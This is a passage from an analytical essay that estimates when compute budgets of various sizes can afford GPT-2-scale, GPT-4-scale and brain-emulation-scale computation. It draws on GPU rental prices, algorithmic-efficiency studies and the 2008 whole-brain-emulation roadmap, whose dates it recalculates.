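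The split assumes that $8 an hour bought 420 trillion operations per second, the speed InfoQ (2021) gives for a Cloud TPU v3. That is the speed of a four-chip device. Karpathy writes "chips", but price records support the larger unit. Google Cloud's documentation labels a single TPU v3 "v3-8", after its eight cores, and each chip has two cores. According to Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud*, a 32-core system cost $32 an hour, or $1 per core. Eight dollars therefore bought eight cores, or four chips.

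These records don't show how many chips OpenAI used. If it used 32 devices, the table is right. If it used 32 individual chips, which make up only eight devices, the run cost about $10,750 and the price fell 147-fold. Hardware still accounts for a factor of 6.3 in that fall, but using fewer peak operations accounts for a factor of only 23. The yearly factor for fewer operations is 1.9 with 32 devices and 1.6 with 32 chips.

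Some of the 94-fold fall may be due to better utilisation. The log of Karpathy's project, nanochat, gives 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the run, which is 50% of what the hardware could have done at peak. OpenAI's utilisation is unknown. If it was also 50%, the entire fall came from better methods and data. If it was 20%, better utilisation accounts for a factor of 2.5, and better methods and data account for the remaining factor of 38.

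Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 to separate the effect of methods from that of data. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together reduced it only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two, so the savings evidently overlap.

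Fifteen is well below 38, perhaps partly because Patel and Han tuned the learning rate for their version of the 2019 recipe, and OpenAI's original run may have been less efficient. The tests also differ. Karpathy aimed to match GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, which a model can do without matching GPT-2 at everything else.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate a general rate. They started from a known relationship between a model's size and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

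loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The fit lets each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, and estimates the growth rates that best match the record. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add up to the rate at which the computation needed for a given loss falls. That computation halved about every eight months, close to a threefold fall each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

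This covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers later teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models evaluated on different tests on a single scale of capability. Its main method estimates that the number of operations required falls sixfold each year, with estimates ranging from twofold to 50-fold across families of models.

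Ho reviewed the weaknesses of both studies in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 2024 study wrongly assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. New data has also widened the study's interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Ho's own guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

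The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. For each of several scores on a combined test, the post finds the models that reached that score with less computation than any before them, and fits a line through them. By the median line, the computation needed falls 16-fold each year; by a weighted average, it falls almost 60-fold.

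The individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the twofold figure rests on two models released five weeks apart. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. The author removed both, and the average fell only to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may do well partly because developers tuned them to the tests, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

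MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures catch-up, the fall in the computation needed to match an existing model's performance. Later developers can train on that model's output, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance while using 3% of the computation that had gone into training the larger model. The first developer to reach a given level of performance has no such output to train on. A forecaster should therefore use a slower rate to estimate when something first becomes possible, and a catch-up rate only for the years after that.

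Estimates near threefold agree less closely than they may seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times between six and eight months. One is from the 2024 study, and another is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third is from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), which attributes a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The cost of running a model can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one, so this estimate only weakly supports the 2024 result.

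### Whether the gains depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the gains. By their account, the 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed newer features and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the changes they tested reduced the computation needed 7.9-fold compared with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test brings the reduction to about 76-fold.

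To explain the gap, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers (the networks behind today's language models) at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. From their results, Epoch AI puts it at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, and get a total improvement since 2012 of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Switching to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data, which also depends on scale, contributes a further factor of 3.7.

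For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvement might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. A lab that keeps training small models should therefore expect smaller gains than the headline rates suggest.

Scale affects an affordable date differently, because the target's scale matters rather than the scale of the buyer's present budget. A laboratory that wants to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will benefit from whatever operations new methods save at that level of performance, even if it can't afford the run for years.

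Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, simply because the models get larger, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The model that laboratory wants to match is already a Transformer, so the number of operations it needs falls only when someone finds a better method or better data. If nothing as important as the Transformer comes along, the rates of improvement from 2012 to 2023 will be too high.

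MIRI's results are evidence against an overly pessimistic reading. They show computing requirements falling quickly from 2023 to 2025, when Transformers were already standard. Better data, distillation and post-training could all contribute, and the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers did not test them. Those experiments also stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs, so the 3,360-fold figure depends on extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude.

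The bias towards large runs may not be permanent either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to them because computing budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed scale.

### The total gain matters more than the yearly rate

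The following table applies the different rates to the laboratory in the $100 billion example, with price-performance growing 49% a year.

| Source of the rate | What it covers | Yearly fall in the requirement | Laboratory's wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better methods | Hardware prices only | None | 28.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Model design and training methods | 1.3-fold | 17.4 |
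| Patel and Han | Recipes and data for small models | 1.57-fold | 13.5 |
| GPT-2, if OpenAI used 32 devices | Methods, data and utilisation | 1.9-fold | 11.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | Model design and training methods | 2.1-fold | 10.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 7.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 5.3 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, with some post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 2.6–3.6 |

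The shortest waits are possible only if better methods cut the number of operations more than 20,000-fold in under four years. There is reason to doubt that such rates can last. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two have broadly similar designs.

A long forecast should therefore limit the total gain from better methods as well as the yearly rate. If better methods reduce the requirement 1,000-fold and then stop improving, the laboratory still needs computation to become 100 times cheaper, which takes 11.5 years. If they stop at 100-fold, computation must become 1,000 times cheaper, which takes 17.3 years. The yearly rate at which methods improve doesn't affect either date, as long as they reach their limit by then.

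A reasonable central estimate is that the number of operations needed to match an existing model's performance falls threefold a year, with a range of 1.6 to 10. Limiting the total reduction to 100- to 1,000-fold would allow at least as much improvement as GPT-2 has seen in seven years. Both ranges are judgments, and the evidence is too weak to narrow them much.

The starting requirement also has to match the starting date. If the model to be matched is four years old and the number of operations needed falls threefold each year, today's methods would need only 1/81 as many operations as its developer used. A forecaster who starts from the original number but counts improvements only from today will put the affordable date almost three years too late.

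## Worked example: a training run the size of GPT-4's

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If only hardware improves, a laboratory with $1 million will be able to pay for an equally large training run around 2037. But because methods have improved too, training a model as good as GPT-4 probably costs less than $1 million already.

### Pricing the run in late 2026

OpenAI has never published the size of the run. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and grades the estimate "likely", which is weaker than "confident" and stronger than "speculative". An H100 at 40% utilisation does 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so, rounding GPT-4's total down slightly:

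2 × 10²⁵ FLOP / 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour = 14 million H100-hours

About 6,500 H100s could finish the job in three months. At $3 an hour, it would cost $42 million.

Rents in late 2026 give a range around that figure. The transaction index reported by EconoTimes was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, which puts the run's cost at $38 million. The median advertised price of $3.53 puts it at $50 million, and the $4.50 that Nebius began charging that month puts it at $63 million. The transaction index is the best starting point because it tracks completed rentals and gives more weight to large ones. It also falls between the H100 rents of September 2024 and June 2025, so the 2026 shortage doesn't distort it much.

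Asianet Newsable reports that the A100, the generation before the H100, also cost more to rent than at the start of the year. An owner who kept a cluster of H100s busy for four years would pay only $20–22 million for the run, but would have to buy the whole cluster first.

Prices may already be lower. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an excess of supply that had built up in just a few weeks. If H100 rents fell back to $1.70, the low point for one-year contracts in October 2025, the run would cost $24 million.

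### When smaller budgets can pay for the same run

The wait for a budget B is the doubling time of price-performance multiplied by log₂($38 million / B). Counting from October 2026, that gives the following dates:

| Budget | Price halvings needed | 49% growth a year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.9 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| $1 million | 5.3 | 2036 | 2037 | 2040 |
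| $10,000 | 11.9 | 2047 | 2051 | 2057 |

A two-year doubling time is reasonable for a renter over about the next decade, so the central estimates for the two larger budgets are 2031 and 2037. The $10,000 date is so far off that the slower rate is safer, which makes 2057 the better guess. Starting from $3 an hour instead of $2.74 would delay every date in the two-year column by three months.

The other inputs can move the $1 million date further:

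| Input | Central value | Range | Change in the $1 million date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1–4 × 10²⁵ | 2 years either way |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30–50% | 0.6 years earlier to 0.8 later |
| Rent per H100-hour | $2.74 | $1.70–4.50 | 1.4 years either way |
| Doubling time | 2 years | 1.7–2.5 years | 1.6 years earlier to 2.6 later |

The ranges for operations and utilisation are judgments. If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely to all shift the date in the same direction, and combining them gives a date between about 2034 and 2041.

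All these dates assume that the whole budget is spent on the final run. A laboratory whose $1 million also has to cover staff and experiments might have only $270,000 left for that run, and would have to wait until about 2041. This estimate uses the same proportions as the earlier example of the firm with $100 million, with 40% of the budget spent on staff and 2.2 times as much computation in total as in the final run. It is probably too pessimistic for a careful team repeating a well-understood recipe, which could spend a smaller share on experiments.

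### Matching GPT-4's performance

If the number of operations needed to match GPT-4 falls threefold a year from March 2023, it will be about 60 times lower by the end of 2026, at roughly 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Renting H100s for that many operations costs about $640,000.

The two answers are more than a decade apart because hardware alone, at one halving every two years, would take almost 12 years to cut the price 60-fold. Better methods made the same cut in less than four years, if the threefold rate is right. A laboratory that waits until 2037 to buy 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also get a much better model than GPT-4. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a third as many operations as GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and the original GPT-4 scores 126.

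The $640,000 estimate is much less certain than the price of the full-sized run. If better methods reduced the computing requirement by only 1.6-fold a year, the slow end of the range, it would be down about sixfold and matching GPT-4 would still cost $6.6 million. The cost would then fall to $1 million in 2029. At the fast end, with total savings limited to a thousandfold, the cost would already be about $38,000.

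For a person with $10,000, the limit on how much better methods can reduce the computation needed to match GPT-4 matters more than the yearly rate of reduction. If they can reduce it by a factor of 1,000, the person can afford to match GPT-4 around 2031, but if the limit is a factor of 100, they have to wait until 2037. Both dates are at least 20 years earlier than the date when they could afford to repeat every operation in the original training run.

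### Evidence from cheaper models

Several developers have trained models that match or beat GPT-4 with a fraction of its training operations. The costs in the table are calculated at $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, regardless of what the developers paid. Scores are on the Epoch AI index.

| Model | Released | Training (FLOP) | Cost at late-2026 rents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | $0.8 million | 120 |
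| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million | 133 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.4 million | 131 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | $4.2 million | 133 |

Gemma 3 27B came out two years after GPT-4, used about a ninth as many operations and scored five points higher. The number of operations required therefore fell about threefold each year, the same as the central estimate. The rate for matching GPT-4 exactly would be somewhat faster, because Gemma 3 27B scored higher. If the requirement has kept falling threefold each year since March 2025, a model as good as Gemma 3 27B would now cost about $760,000 to train.

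The last step is an extrapolation. The strongest documented cases support a cost of $2–4 million more firmly than one below $1 million. The lower end comes from Mistral Small 3, a French model from January 2025 that took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would cost $2.3 million at late-2026 rents. According to another Epoch AI dataset, Mistral Small 3 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 both have a rating of 1,275 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Mistral Small 3 scores 46% and GPT-4 scores 31%.

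Gemma 2 9B comes close to GPT-4 for under $1 million. It scores six points below the original version of GPT-4 and two points below the June 2023 version, which scores 122. The uncertainty intervals for Gemma and the June 2023 version overlap. So a laboratory with $1 million could probably have a model nearly as good as GPT-4 on these tests, even if methods had not improved since mid-2024. That conclusion is too favourable if Gemma's developers tuned it to the tests.

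#### What the published costs leave out

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2.74 an hour, the same run would cost $7.6 million, about a fifth more than the estimate in the table, so estimating a run's cost from its number of operations works reasonably well here.

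The technical report says that its figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. A price for chip-hours also leaves out salaries. If DeepSeek's costs were divided in the proportions assumed for the laboratory above, the full cost would have been about $20 million. This is a rough estimate, because those proportions come from other developers with different salaries and research programmes.

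Adding the same costs to the central estimate raises the price of matching GPT-4 from $640,000 to about $2.3 million. This delays the $1 million date by much less than it did for repeating the run. If prices halve every two years and the computing required falls threefold each year, the total cost falls 4.2-fold a year, and a laboratory with $1 million for the whole project could match GPT-4 in 2027.

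A published cost can also leave out most of the training. Training s1-32B, a reasoning model from January 2025, reportedly took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $19 at $2.74 an hour. The model scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, almost twice GPT-4's score. But the team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which had already taken 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or $6.7 million at late-2026 rents. They also trained it on reasoning produced by one of Google's Gemini models, and the $19 excludes the cost of training that model too.

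Whether a forecaster should count these earlier costs depends on the buyer. A laboratory that can download Qwen2.5-32B doesn't have to pay them, but a government that wants to train a model entirely from its own data has to pay for the equivalent, and may not be able to use another company's model as a teacher. A cost in the millions is more realistic for that government than one in the tens of dollars.

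### What the large spenders did

OpenAI had finished its training run by March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Other companies might have been able to do a run of the same size two or three years earlier, because their largest systems were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. The affordability lag for a laboratory with $1 million is about 14 years, measured from GPT-4's release.

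The lag formula implies that the run would cost $1 million by late 2035, a year and a half earlier than the estimate from today's rental prices. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final run cost $40 million on the developer's own hardware. At cloud prices, it might have cost $80 million. If that cost halved every two years, it would fall to $1 million in 12.6 years.

The difference arises because rents have fallen more slowly than the formula assumes. The cost of renting hardware for the run fell from $80 million to $38 million in just over three and a half years, a rate that halves the cost every 3.4 years. At that rate, $1 million would not buy the run until about 2045. However, the $80 million figure is rough, and the 2026 shortage makes the recent fall look slower than it would in an ordinary year, so 2045 is better treated as a possible late date than as the central forecast.

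#### How many models have reached this scale

While smaller buyers wait, large companies have repeated runs of this size many times. The Epoch AI list includes at least nine later models with estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4.5 and GPT-5
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- **xAI:** Grok-2, Grok 3 and Grok 4
- **Meta:** Llama 3.1-405B
- **Mistral AI:** Mistral Large 2

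The true number is higher, since the list has no estimate for many recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025.

A run of this size is now small for the leading developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its computing power for research. That half could repeat GPT-4's run in less than 17 hours at 40% utilisation. But a laboratory that spends $1 million renting H100s at $2.74 an hour gets less than 3% of the operations the run needs.

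#### How the cost of the largest runs has grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting hardware depreciation and energy. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At that growth rate, the cost would have risen from GPT-4's $40 million to about $300 million by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.

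Grok 4 probably cost more than that. Its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are 25 times GPT-4's total, which implies growth of about fourfold a year between the two releases. This much computing costs $500–560 million on H100s that the developer owns and keeps busy, so the cost of the record run grew about threefold a year. Epoch AI grades its compute estimate for Grok 4 as "speculative", and a single exceptionally large run is weak evidence that the trend has steepened.

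The trend is harder to follow after July 2025 because Grok 4 is still the largest known run. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run in late 2026 would cost a little over $900 million. Cottier and colleagues' forecast of more than $1 billion by 2027 is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. GPT-5 was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's total, but it scores 150 on the capabilities index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's changes in method more than made up for the smaller amount of computation. A forecast of the best available performance therefore can't rely only on the size of the largest run.

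### Using a model without training one

Most people who want GPT-4's abilities don't need to train a model. If a model is "open-weight", meaning its developer has published its parameters, a person with $10,000 can use it even though training it would cost millions of dollars.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. An earlier estimate of the gap for open-weight models of any size was 5 to 22 months.

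Gemma 2 27B, which is small enough for such a card, came out in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4. Its LMArena rating is 1,286, slightly above the 1,275 of GPT-4's June 2023 version. Later small models caught up sooner. In July 2025, Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on a general index of AI performance, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. On LMArena, it was still rated below o1 but above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nine months old.

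These comparisons could make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The price of the card may also be out of date. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has nearly doubled in price, although gaming cards may not have risen as much.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was eight points. This measure is imprecise, because the uncertainty interval for a single model can be wider than the gap. The interval for Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model, runs from 148 to 159.

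Four months is also the lag behind whichever company has the best model at the time, not behind each company. The eight-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Many leading open-weight models are too large for a gaming card, so users have to rent a larger machine or pay a company that runs them.

Using these models can be cheap. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared 11 open-weight models with eight closed ones in September 2026. At the same level of intelligence on a combined test, the cheapest suitable open-weight model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. Running an open-weight model on rented chips cost $0.12–0.35 per million output tokens, so $10,000 would buy between 29 billion and 83 billion tokens.

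Those prices assume that the rented chips are always busy, which is unlikely for one person who asks occasional questions. A company that serves thousands of customers can keep them much busier, so it may offer a lower price than a person could get alone. Ornn also sells data on chip prices, so it has an interest in the paper's argument that demand for open-weight models keeps older chips valuable.

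*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Training on rented chips therefore became more expensive, but someone who looked only at chip rents would have missed that AI was becoming more affordable to use.

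## Worked example: emulating a human brain

The largest unknown for a brain emulation is the size of the computation, because nobody knows how much biological detail the model has to include. A model that tracks only which neurons fire might need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, while one that also tracks the chemistry inside them might need ten million times as much. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the more detailed model would become affordable 58 years after the simpler one. By comparison, forecasters know the size of GPT-4's training run to within a factor of about two.

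Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap therefore gives separate dates for each level of detail. For the simpler of those two models, it gives 2042 and 2019 as dates for a buyer with $1 million, but the 2019 date comes from the speed of the largest machine of the time, which cost about $100 million.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

The roadmap multiplies three numbers: how many things the model tracks, how many operations it takes to update each one, and how many updates it makes per second. A spiking network treats neurons as simple units that send pulses, or spikes, to each other through connections called synapses. An electrophysiological model divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and calculates the electrical behaviour of each. At 1,000 operations per compartment per update and 10,000 updates a second, it needs 10²² FLOP/s. The next level, the metabolome, adds the concentrations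 of about 100 small molecules in every compartment.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Date for $1 million, commodity computers | Date for $1 million, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2119 | 2063 |
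| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2201 | 2111 |

The spiking-network row lists 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but its factors (10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. The printed figure fits a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the number that recent simulations use. Using 10¹⁹ would move the commodity date from 2042 to 2049. The calculations below use the printed 10¹⁸.

Sandberg reports in his later model that the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap leaned towards detailed electrophysiology as the level an emulation would need to simulate. The roadmap concludes that if this level is enough, a full human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the commodity estimates, meeting that date requires a budget of $1 billion, which would be enough in 2049. A budget of $1 million would not be enough until 2068.

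### Three trends from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolate three trends. The first is the price-performance of commodity computers, which had risen tenfold every 5.6 years, measured in instructions per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. Floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly than instruction speed, so they assume that FLOP/s per dollar rises tenfold every 6.4 years.

The second trend is the speed of the machines on the TOP500 list, which rose tenfold every 3.9 years. The roadmap starts this trend from the slowest machine on the list, which ran at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2008 and would have cost around $10 million. On that trend, the slowest listed machine would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in late 2027.

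The third, with a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, is supposed to be the price-performance of supercomputers. Supercomputer prices are rarely public, so the roadmap uses only one, about $100 million for Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, then the world's fastest machine at 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The growth rate comes only from TOP500 speeds, so using it for price-performance assumes that the fastest machine always costs $100 million.

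The roadmap itself gives a reason to doubt this. It suggests that supercomputers had improved faster than single processors because each new machine contained more processors, and extra processors cost money. The third trend therefore counts some growth in spending as a fall in price.

### Recalculating the 2042 and 2019 dates

In millions of FLOP/s per dollar, the roadmap's two price formulas are:

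commodity computers: 2.33 × 10^((t − 2007) / 6.36)

supercomputers: 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)

To get 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million, a buyer needs 10¹² FLOP/s per dollar, or 10⁶ in these units. The commodity formula reaches that level in

2007 + 6.36 × log(10⁶ / 2.33) = 2042.8

which matches the table. The supercomputer formula gives

2008 + 3.7 × log(10⁶ / 10.26) = 2026.5

which is more than seven years later than the printed date. The 2019 date appears only if the calculation ignores price and asks when the fastest machine will be fast enough:

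2008 + 3.7 × log(10¹⁸ / (1.026 × 10¹⁵)) = 2019.1

The same calculation reproduces every later date in the supercomputer column, so they are all dates for a machine that costs about $100 million. The dates for a $1 million machine should be 7.4 years later, which gives 2041 for electrophysiology and 2052 for the metabolome.

The roadmap's adjustment for richer projects leads to a date that is too early. Subtracting 11.1 years for a budget of $1 billion moves the spiking network from 2019 to 2008. But in 2008, $1 billion would have bought ten Roadrunners, which together would have had only 1% of the necessary speed. The price formula gives 2015 for that budget.

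Changing one assumption at a time splits the gap between the two dates:

| Assumption | Date for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine, about $100 million | 2019.1 | |
| $1 million at supercomputer prices | 2026.5 | 7.4 |
| Same starting price, commodity growth rate | 2039.8 | 13.3 |
| Commodity starting price as well | 2042.8 | 3.1 |

The budget accounts for about a third of the gap, and the slower growth rate accounts for more than half. The budget's true share is larger, because the faster rate includes growth in spending.

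The 2042 date is uncertain because the roadmap gives a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for a tenfold rise in instructions per dollar. That range puts the date between 2029 and 2062. A direct fit to floating-point speed per dollar was noisier and gave 7.7 years for a tenfold rise, which would put the date around 2050.

### How the forecasts turned out

The 2019 forecast for the fastest machine was close. In 16-bit arithmetic, Summit was already well past 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that year. In 64-bit arithmetic, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass that speed, in 2022. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) reports that Germany's JUPITER also reached it and ranked fifth, so at least five machines had done so by June 2026.

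The supercomputer price forecast was much too optimistic. El Capitan does 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64 bits and cost about $600 million, which works out to 2,900 million FLOP/s per dollar. For late 2024, the supercomputer formula predicts about 130 times that figure, and the commodity formula predicts about half of it.

El Capitan is 1,700 times as fast as Roadrunner but cost six times as much. Price-performance therefore rose about 280-fold in 16 years, or tenfold every 6.7 years, which is close to the roadmap's commodity rate. On that trend, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64 bits will cost $1 million around 2042. Two machines with approximate prices are weak evidence for a growth rate, and the exact match between 2042 and the roadmap's date is partly luck. But they do suggest that a given level of supercomputer performance becomes cheap long after it first becomes available.

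At 16-bit precision, an H100 gives 38,000 million FLOP/s per dollar at its 2025 price. That is about 20 times what the commodity formula predicts for that year, but a fourteenth of what the supercomputer formula predicts.

### What 10¹⁸ FLOP/s costs today

At 16-bit precision and peak speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes about 1,010 H100s. The chips alone cost $26 million, so their price would have to halve 4.7 times to reach $1 million. If price-performance keeps growing 49% a year, that will happen in 2033 or 2034. With the more cautious doubling time of 2.5 years, it will happen in 2037.

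Those dates are too early for a working machine. At 40% utilisation the buyer needs about 2,500 chips, which cost $114–131 million with servers and a network. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, that falls to $1 million around 2043. Electricity would add about $3 million a year today, though this should fall to less than a tenth by then if chips keep getting more efficient.

Precision matters as much as utilisation. El Capitan is 25 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. At El Capitan's price, a buyer who needs 64 bits pays about $345 million for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The 2042 date assumes that 64-bit price-performance keeps improving as it did between Roadrunner and El Capitan, which now looks optimistic because chip designers are giving up 64-bit speed.

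Nobody has shown which precision a faithful emulation needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* assumes 16-bit operations when it estimates computing power, but 32-bit numbers when it estimates memory.

### Electrophysiology and the world's chips

The electrophysiological model needs 10,000 times as much computing power as the spiking network. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to 20 million H100s. At peak speed and 16-bit precision, they would together provide 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, twice what one emulation needs to run in real time. At 40% utilisation, they would fall slightly short.

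A single data centre may soon have enough computing power to do the same, though its owner would have to choose to use it for brain emulation. Colossus 2 has a peak of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the computing power of the largest data centre grows 2.5-fold a year, its peak will reach 10²² FLOP/s in about 2028, and it will be able to sustain that rate at 40% utilisation in late 2029.

The date is much later for a laboratory with $1 million. The chips would cost $263 billion today, so their price would have to halve about 18 times to reach $1 million. At 2.5 years per halving, that would happen around 2070, close to the roadmap's date of 2068. The affordability lag is therefore about 40 years.

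Brain emulation might never become affordable. If the price of computation falls 100,000-fold and then levels off, as *GATE* assumes, the chips for this model will never cost less than $2.6 million. If it falls a millionfold, as Cotra's forecast allows, they will eventually cost $263,000. Even then, emulating the brain at the level of its metabolome would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The largest simulations so far

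Several groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, or have prepared to.

| Model | Machine | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas | 32 Nvidia V100s | 4.1 million | 24 billion |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion |
| Simple spiking network | K computer | 1.86 billion | 11 trillion |
| Digital Brain, human scale | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 48 trillion |
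| CerebroSim, human scale | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion |
| Human cortex scale (projected) | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion |

The mouse simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes for only 9 million neurons because it modelled their biophysics. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one in the same detail and at the same speed would take almost 10,000 Fugakus.

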